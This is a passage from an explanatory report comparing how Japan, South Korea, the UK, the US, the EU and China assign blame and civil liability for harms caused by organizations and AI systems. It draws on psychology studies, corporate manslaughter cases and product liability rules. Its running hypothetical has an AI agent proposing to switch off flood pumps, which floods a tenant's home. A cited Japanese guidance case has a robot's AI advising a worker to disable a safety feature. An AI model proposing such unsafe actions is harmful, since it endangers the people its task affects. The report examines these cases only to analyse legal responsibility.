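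These results support Haley, but they are weaker evidence against Kawashima than they seem. Ginsburg and Hoetker measured culture mainly by whether a prefecture was one of the three most urban (Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto), which is a crude measure of how much people value harmony, as Ginsburg and Hoetker partly acknowledge. The study also explains a change within Japan, not the gap between Japan and the United States. A stable preference for avoiding court could keep the litigation rate low for decades while reforms move it up or down.

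The evidence against Tanase has a similar weakness. Ginsburg and Hoetker reasoned that if alternatives to court were holding litigation down, use of those alternatives should have fallen as lawsuits rose. Instead, cases at traffic-accident centres rose from 22,359 in 1989 to 40,218 in 2002, while accident suits in the lower courts rose from 4,260 to 6,712. But the centres handled about five times as many cases as those courts in 1989 and six times as many in 2002, so they could still have been keeping many disputes out of court.

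Later events fit Haley's theory less well. Mehra notes that after 2002 the number of lawyers and judges kept growing and the economy stayed weak, yet new cases levelled off or fell. They surged again from 2007 to 2008, in the middle of what *Litigation or Litigiousness* calls Japan's "litigation bubble", mainly because a new law against high-interest loans led borrowers to sue for what they had overpaid. Loans had also driven much of the increase in the 1990s. Because so many of the cases were about debt, the number of cases is weak evidence of whom people blame for an accident.

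The number of suits per dispute is a better measure, since a place with few accidents will have few accident suits whatever its residents think of courts. Ramseyer (2014), in *Litigation and Social Capital*, used this measure for divorces and traffic accidents, where the number of disputes is known. He found that close-knit communities did not sue less, though they should if a wish for harmony keeps people out of court.

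Shareholder suits support the same conclusion. Japan copied a US procedure that lets shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf, but according to Puchniak, shareholders hardly used it for nearly four decades. Scholars once took this as a sign that Japanese shareholders valued harmony above money. In 1993 Japan effectively cut the filing fee, which Ginsburg and Hoetker say no doubt encouraged such suits.

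Ramseyer's *John Haley and the American Discovery of Japanese Law* presents Haley's later summary as the field's consensus that people in Japan settle or sue depending on which they expect to serve them better. Ramseyer is a party to the debate, so others might describe the consensus differently. Still, most of the evidence favours institutions over culture as the main reason for Japan's low rate of lawsuits. Culture may also contribute, but nobody has measured how much.

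### Do Japanese and American people blame differently before they sue?

People have to blame someone before they can sue them, so culture could also affect litigation at this earlier step. Mehra tested this by showing wordless cartoons of accidents to 133 law students and 212 other adults. In one, a train frightens the horses pulling a carriage, and the driver can't hold them. In another, a man falls ill from contaminated water, gets an injection from a doctor and then collapses. In the third, a cyclist falls in the rain after a pedestrian steps into the road. Participants marked pictures of whatever they attributed each accident to, and could mark several or none.

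| Share who marked each answer | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage driver (law students) | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| Carriage driver (other adults) | 34.0% | 13.9% |
| Nothing, in the carriage story (other adults) | 5.8% | 21.3% |
| Nothing, in the injection story (other adults) | 6.8% | 25.0% |
| Doctor (law students) | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Doctor (other adults) | 41.7% | 31.5% |

Mehra predicted that Americans would choose human actions more often, and other causes or nothing less often. Of 18 comparisons, six supported the predictions, one went significantly the other way and eleven showed no significant difference. About one in 18 should reach significance by chance. After a standard correction for this, only the results in the second, third and fourth rows of the table remain significant. Two of those three depend on participants marking nothing, which could mean that they blamed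 nobody or that they skipped the question.

The result for the doctor fits a simple cultural explanation least well. Japanese law students were more likely than American ones to blame him, which Mehra suggests may reflect years of news coverage of medical errors in Japan. Yet Japanese patients file relatively few malpractice claims. Ramseyer (2010) argues in *The Effect of Universal Health Insurance on Malpractice Claims* that most of the court faults scholars cite to explain this do not exist. Whatever the explanation, being ready to blame doctors evidently doesn't guarantee many lawsuits against them.

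Law can shape how people blame, so even a clear difference in blame between cultures would not show that culture shapes law. Sanders and colleagues argue that legal categories give people ready-made descriptions of events. Jurors, for example, use ideas such as "manslaughter" and "self-defense" to work out what a defendant did. People who grow up hearing about large verdicts against companies may learn to look for a defendant. Mehra accepts that the causation could run either way.

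### Chinese and American arbitrators

Lawyers and judges apply the law, so their habits of thought may matter more than the public's. Researchers compared Chinese and American commercial arbitrators, who decide business disputes in place of a court. The Chinese arbitrators made higher awards when one firm had broken its contract with another, partly because they were more likely to attribute the violation to something inside the firm. The gap grew when some evidence pointed to the firm and some to outside circumstances.

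The researchers had predicted this from the theory of collective agency, and it matches the pattern in the bull and herd experiment, this time among professionals. It also contradicts the idea that people in collectivist countries are generally more forgiving, because the Chinese arbitrators were harsher. If the property firm took the agent's developer to arbitration over the flood, the arbitrators' background could affect the award most when each side had a plausible case.

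But the explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Chinese and American arbitrators also learn different contract law and see different awards in their work, and either could affect what they consider a normal sum. The study covers disputes between firms, so it can't show whether arbitrators would differ over an individual employee's mistake.

### Who is guilty when an organization causes a death?

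Criminal law is a better test of the mirror thesis than lawsuits, because a conviction is an official judgment that someone deserves blame. The four countries below differ greatly in whom they can convict when an organization's poor safety kills someone.

| | Who can be guilty | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Individuals | The person's negligence at work caused the death | Five years in prison or a fine of ¥1 million |
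| South Korea | The chief executive or an equivalent manager, and the company | The manager neglected a legal duty to organize safety, and this caused the death | For the manager, at least one year in prison or a fine of up to ₩1 billion; for the company, a fine of up to ₩5 billion |
| United Kingdom | The organization | A gross breach of its duty of care, to which senior management contributed substantially | An unlimited fine |
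| United States | The company, and individuals who committed the crime | In federal law, an employee committed a crime on the job, at least partly to benefit the company | Depends on the crime and the state |

Japan's approach produced no convictions for one of the country's worst rail disasters. On 25 April 2005, a JR West commuter train took a curve near Amagasaki at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70, and hit an apartment building. The crash killed 107 people, including the 23-year-old driver, who was running late after overshooting a station. Investigators concluded that worry about this mistake had probably distracted him. JR West sent drivers who made such errors to retraining that many experienced as punishment.

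Prosecutors could charge only managers, because the driver was dead and Japan's Penal Code has no homicide offence for companies. They charged a former JR West president who had been in charge of rail safety in 1996, when the company rebuilt the curve to be much tighter. A court acquitted him in 2012. A panel of citizens forced the prosecution of three other former presidents in 2010, and the Supreme Court confirmed their acquittals in 2017. It reasoned that the company had more than 2,000 similar curves and that the executives had no particular reason to see this one as dangerous.

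This reasoning is hard to fault if the question is what each executive could foresee. It also shows how an organization can fail without any one person being guilty. The danger came from the combination of the curve, the timetable and the retraining, and a different manager knew about each.

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act deals with this by requiring the chief executive to set up a working safety system. The law took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 workers, and in January 2024 for those with at least five. It also covers members of the public killed by defective products, public facilities or transport. A chief executive can be guilty without having foreseen the particular accident, but only if the executive's own neglect caused it. This is different from proxy blame, because an executive who arrived after the accident would not be guilty.

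In September 2025, a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years in prison over a 2024 factory fire that killed 23 workers. It was the longest sentence in the law's first few years. But South Korea's National Assembly Research Service reported in 2025 that authorities were still investigating nearly three quarters of about 1,250 cases, and that courts had suspended the sentence in about 86% of convictions. Deaths in the workplace accidents that the labour ministry investigates fell from 644 in 2022 to 589 in 2024, but a slump in construction could explain some of the drop.

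Britain took the opposite route and made the organization itself the offender. Under the old law, to convict an organization, prosecutors had to find one very senior person who was personally guilty of manslaughter. This was feasible for small firms but nearly impossible for large ones, and the case against the ferry company P&O over a capsizing that killed 193 people collapsed in 1990. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets a jury consider how senior managers as a group ran the organization. Even so, prosecutors have won only a few dozen convictions, mostly against small and medium-sized firms, where it is still much easier to trace a failure to senior managers.

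American federal law goes furthest in treating employees' acts as the company's own. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railroad could be guilty of a crime its employees had committed while doing their jobs, and later courts applied this even when the employee had ignored company policy. Many states instead require that a senior manager was involved. Some state laws also allow companies to be convicted of homicide. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individual. Such cases are rare, and federal courts sentence only about a hundred organizations a year for crimes of all kinds.

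The mirror thesis fits these laws poorly. The two most individualist countries in the table punish organizations for deaths, while Japan punishes only individuals. Japan and South Korea, which researchers usually class together as collectivist, have very different laws. Legal history is a more plausible explanation. Japan's code drew heavily on German law, which doesn't treat companies as criminals. The American judges of 1909 worried that the government could not control commerce if companies, which did most of the business, were immune. Four countries and one type of crime are a small sample, but the prediction fails for the two countries that psychologists have compared most.

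### How far Japanese law departs from public opinion

The JR West case suggests that many Japanese people would hold executives to account where the law does not. Professional prosecutors declined to charge the three former presidents, but a panel of 11 citizens drawn at random from the voter rolls overruled them, which required at least eight votes. Another such panel forced the trial of three former executives of TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. Courts acquitted the defendants in both cases, and the Supreme Court ended the TEPCO case in 2025. However, a panel decides only whether a case should go to trial, without hearing a full defence, so its members may have wanted a public examination more than a conviction.

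Whether the Japanese public wants to punish companies is less clear. In the 1993 survey, Tokyo residents held companies highly responsible, but most of those who wanted something done to the company in the factory story asked for repair, and hardly any asked for a legal penalty. Japanese law therefore matched what people wanted done, though not their views about who was responsible. Opinion may have changed since. Relatives of people who died in the JR West crash have campaigned for a new offence that would apply to organizations.

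### Should the law follow public intuition?

*The Utility of Desert* (1997), by the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley, makes the best-known argument that liability law should follow local ideas about blame. They observe that most people usually obey the law without thinking about punishment, because their friends and families would disapprove of a crime and because they regard the law as a reliable guide to what is wrong. They argue that the law loses that authority if it often convicts people whom the community considers blameless, or lets off people it considers guilty. Witnesses then become less willing to help, jurors less willing to convict, and ordinary people less willing to trust the law when they are unsure what is right.

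Some experimental evidence supports this. In Janice Nadler's *Flouting the Law* (2005), Americans who had read about laws they considered unjust said they would be more willing to break unrelated laws. The study measured what people said soon after reading a story, so it doesn't show how many unjust verdicts it would take to change what they do. Japanese courts have acquitted executives after two national disasters, and the country still has very little crime. Much else affects crime, so this isn't a fair test, but it suggests that any loss of compliance from a few famous cases is small.

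One objection to having the law follow local intuitions about blame is that they can be wrong. Some participants in the tainted-lunch study blamed a principal who had not yet arrived at the school, and some American mock jurors moved an AI system's share of the fault to the victim. A law that followed such judgments would punish people for things they did not do. Robinson accepts that what a community thinks people deserve can differ from what they really deserve. He argues that ignoring the community's views does practical harm, but a legislature could decide to accept that harm.

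Another objection is that the party people blame may not be the one best placed to prevent the next accident. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the flood had a 3% chance of happening each year, making the expected loss $3,000 a year. Having an employee investigate every proposal properly might cost $20,000 a year in working time, while the developer could spend $200 per building to block the agent from switching off flood pumps, so only the block would cost less than the expected loss. If the law followed observers who blamed the employee, it would put pressure on someone who can't afford the damages and can't change the software, and the developer would have little reason to act unless its customers demanded it.

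These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of law. Robinson and Darley write about criminal convictions, in which a court publicly declares that someone did wrong. A rule can make the developer pay for the flood without any such declaration. People accept that an insurer pays for a fire it did not start, and they could probably accept a developer paying on similar terms. It therefore seems reasonable to give public intuition a good deal of weight in deciding whom to imprison, but much less in deciding who should bear a loss.

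Even in criminal law, it is often unclear which intuition to follow. Americans in Mehra's study were more than twice as likely as Japanese adults to blame the carriage driver, but 66% of the Americans did not blame him. A law that blamed him because Americans supposedly do would have gone against most of the Americans who took part. Robinson and Robert Kurzban found that Americans rank the seriousness of theft, assault and killing in almost the same order, which suggests that they disagree less about deliberate wrongs. Accidents inside organizations are a harder case, because people disagree about who had a duty to prevent them.

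South Korea's law is an example of this disagreement. One supporter, the mother of a young worker killed by a conveyor belt at a power plant, started a petition that gathered 100,000 signatures. Employers' associations opposed the bill and have since asked for lighter penalties, arguing that the law punishes executives for accidents they could not have prevented.

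## Who pays when an AI system causes harm in the main jurisdictions?

Civil liability determines who bears a loss, even in a case like the flooded home, where nobody died and no prosecutor would take an interest. In all six jurisdictions below, the tenant's most obvious claim is against the property firm. The jurisdictions differ much more on claims against the company that developed the AI agent. From 9 December 2026, a tenant in the European Union (EU) will have the best chance of making that company pay.

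The comparison assumes that everyone involved is in the same country and that the tenant lost $100,000 worth of belongings. It also assumes that a court dividing the fault would put 60% on the property firm (including its employee), 30% on the agent's developer and 10% on the tenant, who ignored a warning. It leaves out any claim the tenant may have under the lease, because leases vary so much.

Vicarious liability works much the same everywhere, so the firm has to pay if the employee was careless in clicking "approve". The tenant can also argue that the firm itself was careless, for instance because it made one click the only check on equipment that keeps homes dry. Either way, the tenant has to prove that somebody was careless, not just that the agent made a bad proposal.

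### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will soon make claims against developers much easier. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from the original 9 December.

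The agent's developer is a manufacturer under these rules. The model's developer can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the problem came from the agent's design, for example because the agent's developer connected the model to flood pumps without any safeguard. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the tenant can also sue its importer or authorized representative. The property firm is not liable under the Directive unless it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it.

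Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, so the firm could not use it to recover the cost of repairing its building. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not damage to property the victim used only for work. A tenant who sold clothes from home could claim for a ruined sofa but not for ruined stock.

The tenant has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. This could be very hard for someone who has never seen the software, so the Directive helps in several ways:

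1. The tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a log showing that the agent proposed switching off the pump.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of how the agent handles safety equipment. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
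4. Once the tenant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It normally can't avoid liability by showing that a later software update introduced the defect if it controlled that update.

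Under the Directive, the employee's click does not reduce what the developer owes the tenant, because only the victim's own fault, not a third party's conduct, can reduce a manufacturer's liability. A developer with 30% of the fault might therefore have to pay $90,000 and then try to recover some of it from the property firm under national law.

The developer's best argument is probably that the agent wasn't defective, because it only made proposals and nobody is entitled to expect every proposal to be safe when a human has to approve it. The tenant could reply that courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes employees approving proposals without much thought. The tenant's argument seems stronger if one click was enough to stop the pump and the screen gave no warning. No court has yet had to decide this under the new rules.

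In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with fault-based claims like the one against the property firm. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The tenant therefore gets help in proving a case against the developer but not against the firm. If the agent was as safe as anyone could expect and the firm used it badly, the tenant is no better off than before.

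National law also decides whether the tenant can sue the employee. In France, employees who stay within their assigned task are generally not liable to outsiders. In Germany, the tenant can sue the employee, but the employer normally has to cover the whole cost if the employee's carelessness was slight and part of it if the carelessness was ordinary. A German employer can avoid vicarious liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

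Many member states are late in turning the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no known progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Until Austria passes its law, a tenant in Vienna would have to rely on the existing rules, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or try to sue the Austrian state for being late.

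The rules will still differ after every country has implemented the Directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also word the test for presumptions less strictly than the Directive's "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumptions easier for claimants to obtain. The Directive allows Finland to deny the defence, but courts may have to decide whether countries can relax the test for presumptions.

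### The United Kingdom

Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the European directive that the EU is now replacing. The Act imposes strict liability for defective "goods" and electricity. Software inside a pump can make the pump defective, but an AI agent accessed through the cloud probably isn't a product under the Act. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because of AI and other digital products.

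Northern Ireland is an exception because it follows many EU rules on goods. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026. A tenant in Belfast could therefore have a strict liability claim against the developer, while a tenant in Liverpool with the same agent and flood would have to prove negligence.

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the Liverpool tenant would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and caused the flood by doing so. The claim against the property firm is easier. If both companies are liable for the same damage, the tenant can collect the full $90,000 from either, and a court can then divide that amount between them.

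The employee is personally liable for negligence, although a tenant has little reason to sue someone with less money than the employer. The employer could try to recover its payment from the employee, which the House of Lords allowed in 1957 in a case about a lorry driver who had injured his father at work. Insurers later agreed to use this right only in unusual cases, such as collusion. In practice, an employee in Britain who gives approval has more reason to fear losing the job than paying damages.

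### The United States

In the United States, state law governs liability for the flood. The tenant would have to prove negligence by the employee, the firm or the developer, and the firm is liable for the employee's negligence. The employee is also personally liable, but usually has too little money to be worth suing.

A strict liability claim against the developer depends on whether the agent counts as a product, which courts have traditionally taken to mean something tangible. Some courts have begun to treat software as a product too. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. An agent that switches off physical equipment looks more like a product than an app that only provides information does, but few courts have ruled on a similar case.

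States differ most in how they convert shares of fault into damages. The table applies four rules to the flood. The first three rows assume comparative negligence, which reduces the $100,000 by the tenant's own 10% share of fault, so the tenant can collect at most $90,000 in total.

| Rule | Most the firm can owe | Most the developer can owe | What the tenant gets if the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
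| Proportionate liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The choice between proportionate liability and joint and several liability mainly determines who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay. This could matter a good deal for AI agents because many of the companies that build them are young and may not survive a few large claims.

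Only a handful of states still apply contributory negligence. Most others reduce the victim's compensation in proportion to their fault, and many of these deny it entirely once that fault reaches a set level. In a state with a 50% bar, a tenant with $100,000 in losses receives $51,000 if they are 49% at fault and nothing if they are 50% at fault.

Under these cut-offs, whether a plaintiff recovers anything can depend on where jurors put blame that they would like to place on the AI itself. Suppose a juror thinks that the tenant is 40% at fault, the firm 40% and the AI agent 20%. If the firm had to answer for its agent, the tenant would receive $60,000. But the AI can't be a defendant, so the juror has to reassign its 20%. Keeping the other two shares in proportion raises each to 50%. Under a 50% bar, the tenant then gets nothing, although the juror's view of what the tenant did hasn't changed.

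Jurors could avoid this result by adjusting their findings, but the mock jurors Nguyen and colleagues tested rarely did. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned the rules and saw a live calculation of what each party would pay as they entered percentages. Few moved a party across a cut-off. Those who did explained the change with a new argument about the facts and never mentioned the rule or the money. They may have been sincere, or they may have known that jurors aren't supposed to work backwards from the payment.

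Some evidence from real trials suggests that cut-offs affect verdicts. In a comparison by Best and Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on victims in states where that would end the claim, though those states may differ in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues propose making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims if a defendant is insolvent, but it would not help a tenant whose own share of the fault had already crossed a cut-off.

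Colorado has a rule specifically for dividing responsibility between AI developers and deployers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, courts will divide it according to each company's relative fault. The rule covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, but only in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone. It would not apply to the flood, but it could apply if the same property firm used AI to screen rental applications and the system rejected people because of their race.

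The Colorado rule makes a developer liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or otherwise provided for. The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination. Without that ban, a large developer could insist that every customer pay for the developer's mistakes, and the court's division of fault would have little effect on who ultimately paid. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the law as narrower than the state's earlier AI act, which it replaced before that act took effect.

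### Japan

Japan has the most detailed official account of how existing law applies to AI accidents. Its economy ministry, METI, published its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) in April, after companies complained that there were too few court decisions for them to know their legal position. The guidance creates no new rules, and judges can disagree with it.

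Japan's main liability provisions are in its Civil Code. Article 709 makes people liable for harm they cause intentionally or negligently, Article 715 makes employers liable for harm their employees cause at work, and Article 719 lets a victim collect the full amount from any of several joint wrongdoers. The Product Liability Act imposes strict liability, but only for movable things, so it doesn't cover stand-alone software.

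One of several hypothetical cases that METI's experts analyzed closely resembles the flood. A delivery company's AI route planner sends a large truck down a narrow road. The driver hesitates but goes ahead because the schedule is tight and delays carry penalties. The truck runs off the road, damaging a customer's goods. The experts conclude that the driver is probably at fault, since it is usually easy to see that a road is too narrow, and that the employer has to pay. They find it hard to imagine the AI's developer being liable, because it had told the company that drivers must check the road themselves.

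They rely partly on a 2018 court case in which a car's navigation system led a driver onto a narrow, overgrown road and the car got scratched. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim against the system's manufacturers, reasoning that the driver was in the best position to judge whether the road was safe.

The employee in the flood case has a better excuse than either driver because the employee could see only what was on the screen, while a driver can look at the road. METI accepts that a developer may have to build in protection when users can't easily foresee or control a risk. In another of its cases, a warehouse robot's built-in AI advises a worker to disable a safety feature. The experts suggest that the robot may be defective if nothing stops employees from making such dangerous changes. By the same reasoning, the agent's developer should perhaps have made it harder to switch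 off a flood pump.

However, the warehouse robot is a physical product, unlike the building agent. If the pump's maker had sold the agent as part of the pump, the tenant could claim under strict liability, even if the AI ran on a distant server. If the property firm bought the agent separately, the tenant would have to prove that the developer was negligent. This difference seems hard to justify, since the tenant's home is flooded in both cases.

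METI's most important distinction is between AI that assists human judgment and AI that replaces it. With assistive AI, the legal question is whether the person who made the final decision took proper care. The delivery system is assistive, and an agent that waits for approval would normally be too. With AI that replaces human judgment, the question is whether the company set up and ran the whole process properly. METI borrows this idea from court decisions about cash machines, which pay out money without a bank employee checking each withdrawal.

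An AI system can count as a replacement only if it offers benefits that would be hard to achieve with a human in the loop and works at least as safely as a reasonable person would. A company can't escape its duty to check an unreliable system by removing the human approval step. If the system qualifies and the company ran it carefully, the company isn't negligent just because the system made a mistake. If the developer was careful too, nobody is liable and the tenant bears the loss. A tenant in the EU could still claim compensation from the developer if the system was defective.

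Proof is also harder in Japan than it will be in the EU. Japanese courts can order a company to produce documents and can treat the other side's claims as true if the company refuses, but the company may resist by citing trade secrets. Judges have sometimes presumed negligence or a defect in other fields, such as medicine. METI thinks they might do so in AI cases, but only exceptionally.

Causation could be hard to prove even when the negligence is clear. METI gives the example of a firm that uses an inspection system with 70% accuracy when it should have used one with 90%. If the better system would have caught everything that the worse one did, it would also have caught 20 of every 30 objects that the worse one missed, so there is a two-thirds chance that it would have prevented any particular injury. American courts normally ask whether causation is more likely than not, so the victim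 could recover full damages. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", and two thirds may not be enough. In some mercury-poisoning cases, Japanese courts instead multiplied the damages by the probability of causation, which would give the victim here about two thirds of the loss. METI regards this as a narrow exception.

In Japan, a negligent employee is personally liable, but courts limit how much of the compensation an employer can recover from the employee. In 2020, the Supreme Court held that an employee who has compensated a victim can recover a fair share from the employer. That case concerned a truck driver, but the same reasoning should protect an office worker who approves an AI agent's proposals.

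Japan's product liability law may eventually move closer to the EU's. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the Consumer Affairs Agency has studied what the new European Directive could mean for the Product Liability Act.

### South Korea

South Korea's rules resemble Japan's. Article 750 of its Civil Act covers liability for fault, Article 756 covers employers' liability for their employees, and Article 760 makes joint wrongdoers each liable for the full amount. An employer can avoid liability by proving that it took care in choosing and supervising the employee, but courts seldom accept this. The employee is also liable to the person harmed, but courts limit how much the employer can recover from the employee.

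South Korea's strict liability law covers only movable products, so most lawyers think it excludes stand-alone software. For physical products, though, South Korean victims have had help proving their claims for longer than Europeans have. In 2000, the Supreme Court presumed that a television was defective because it had exploded during normal use. Parliament later wrote a similar rule into the Product Liability Act. Courts now presume both the defect and the causal link if the victim shows that the harm happened during normal use, that it came from something under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that it wouldn't ordinarily happen without a defect.

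This would help the tenant if the agent came built into the pump. Even then, the manufacturer could argue that it did not have exclusive control of the pump, because an employee of the property firm approved the switch-off. The new European rules are more generous to claimants because their presumptions do not require exclusive control.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to manage the risks of certain AI systems and to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but it has no rules on who compensates victims. A breach of the Act's safety duties could still help a victim show that a company was careless.

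### China

China protects employees more clearly than most of the other jurisdictions. Under Article 1191 of its Civil Code, the employer is liable for harm that employees cause in their work and can recover the money from an employee only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. A routine click on "approve" would probably not be gross negligence unless the screen showed an obvious warning.

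The tenant could sue the developer for negligence under Article 1165, or for a defective product under Article 1202, which imposes strict liability. Chinese law defines products as things processed or manufactured for sale, and lawyers disagree about whether this includes software. The Hangzhou Internet Court recently treated a generative AI chatbot as a service instead of a product, and therefore required proof of fault, partly because it reasoned that such a chatbot's answers aren't usually very dangerous. An agent that controls pumps can be, so another court could treat the flood differently.

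Copyright cases give some idea of the precautions Chinese courts expect AI companies to take. In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its website had generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court found that the company had not taken reasonable care, because it had no complaints system, did not warn users about the risk of infringement and did not label its images as AI-generated. The company had bought access to the underlying model from another firm, which suggests that a business can't avoid its own duty of care by using someone else's AI.

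If both companies are liable in China, the tenant may have to collect from each separately. Under Article 1172, people who independently contribute to the same harm each pay according to their share when no single contribution would have been enough to cause it. The agent's proposal and the employee's approval were both necessary, so the property firm would probably owe $60,000 and the developer $30,000. If the developer went bankrupt, the tenant would lose $30,000, as would a tenant in an American state with proportionate liability.

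### Where the cost falls

| | Who probably pays the tenant | Is stand-alone software a product? | Claim against the developer | Is the employee liable to the tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, new rules | Developer or property firm | Yes | Strict liability, with help on proof | Depends on the country |
| UK | Property firm | Probably not, except in Northern Ireland under the new EU rules | Negligence | Yes, but rarely pays |
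| US | Property firm, sometimes the developer | Courts disagree | Negligence, or strict liability if the agent is a product | Yes, but rarely pays |
| Japan | Property firm | No | Negligence, which is hard to prove if a human had to approve | Yes, but can recover a fair share from the employer |
| South Korea | Property firm | Probably not | Negligence | Yes, but the employer bears much of the cost |
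| China | Property firm, with the developer paying its own share if liable | Unsettled | Negligence, or strict liability if the agent is a product | Generally not |

The legal rules in the table do not match the divisions that psychologists have found between countries. Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea differ greatly in individualism, yet in all four the employee is liable, the employer usually pays, and the developer of stand-alone software is harder to hold liable. China and France, which psychologists would rarely group together, both shield the employee. China's rule for dividing the loss is also closer to that of many American states than to Japan's.

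In the Japanese guidance, the experts start with the delivery driver, and the company then pays because its driver was at fault. They consider the company's own negligence mainly when it ordered drivers to follow the AI or when the AI replaced human judgment altogether. This approach is particularly hard to explain by collective agency. If people in Japan tend to see organizations as actors in their own right, one might expect the experts to start with the company.

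Attitudes toward developers don't match the law well either. In the drone experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, participants from OECD countries, most of them European, assigned less responsibility to an AI's programmer and seller than Indian participants did. Yet the EU is now making software developers strictly liable. Its lawmakers were updating a 1985 law that no longer suited digital products, and little suggests they were responding to public anger at programmers.

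Legal borrowing explains many of the similarities better than culture does. Japan and South Korea both drew on the 1985 European directive when they wrote their product liability laws, and Britain adopted it as a member of the European Community. Countries may also arrive at similar rules for practical reasons. For example, employers everywhere tend to have more money and insurance than their employees and are better able to change how people work.

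Culture could still affect how judges apply these rules, because terms such as "reasonable care" and "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" leave a lot of room for judgment. A court that expects employees to question the agent will put more of the fault on the property firm, and one that expects the agent to be safe even when employees click without thinking will put more on the developer. Few courts have decided a case like the flood, so it is too early to tell whether judges in different countries would interpret the same terms differently.

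## Who was held responsible in past cases of harm by automated systems?

In real cases, people have gone to prison or lost their homes, and one company faces a bill of $243 million. The answers people give in an experiment have no such consequences. Verdicts and settlements show who bore the consequences, but they aren't a pure measure of blame, since they also depend on the evidence, on who can afford lawyers and on which parties can legally be held liable.

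In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who were used to the automation suddenly had to fly by hand. Public attention centred on the pilots' mistakes.

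A person is in a moral crumple zone when they are blamed as the nearest human but had little real control over what happened. A driver who could easily have prevented a crash doesn't fit this description, however much blame the driver gets.

### Uber and Tesla

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the backup driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 45 mph, a car travels about 110 metres in that time, more than twice the distance a typical car needs to stop. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied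 on the backup driver to do it. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact.

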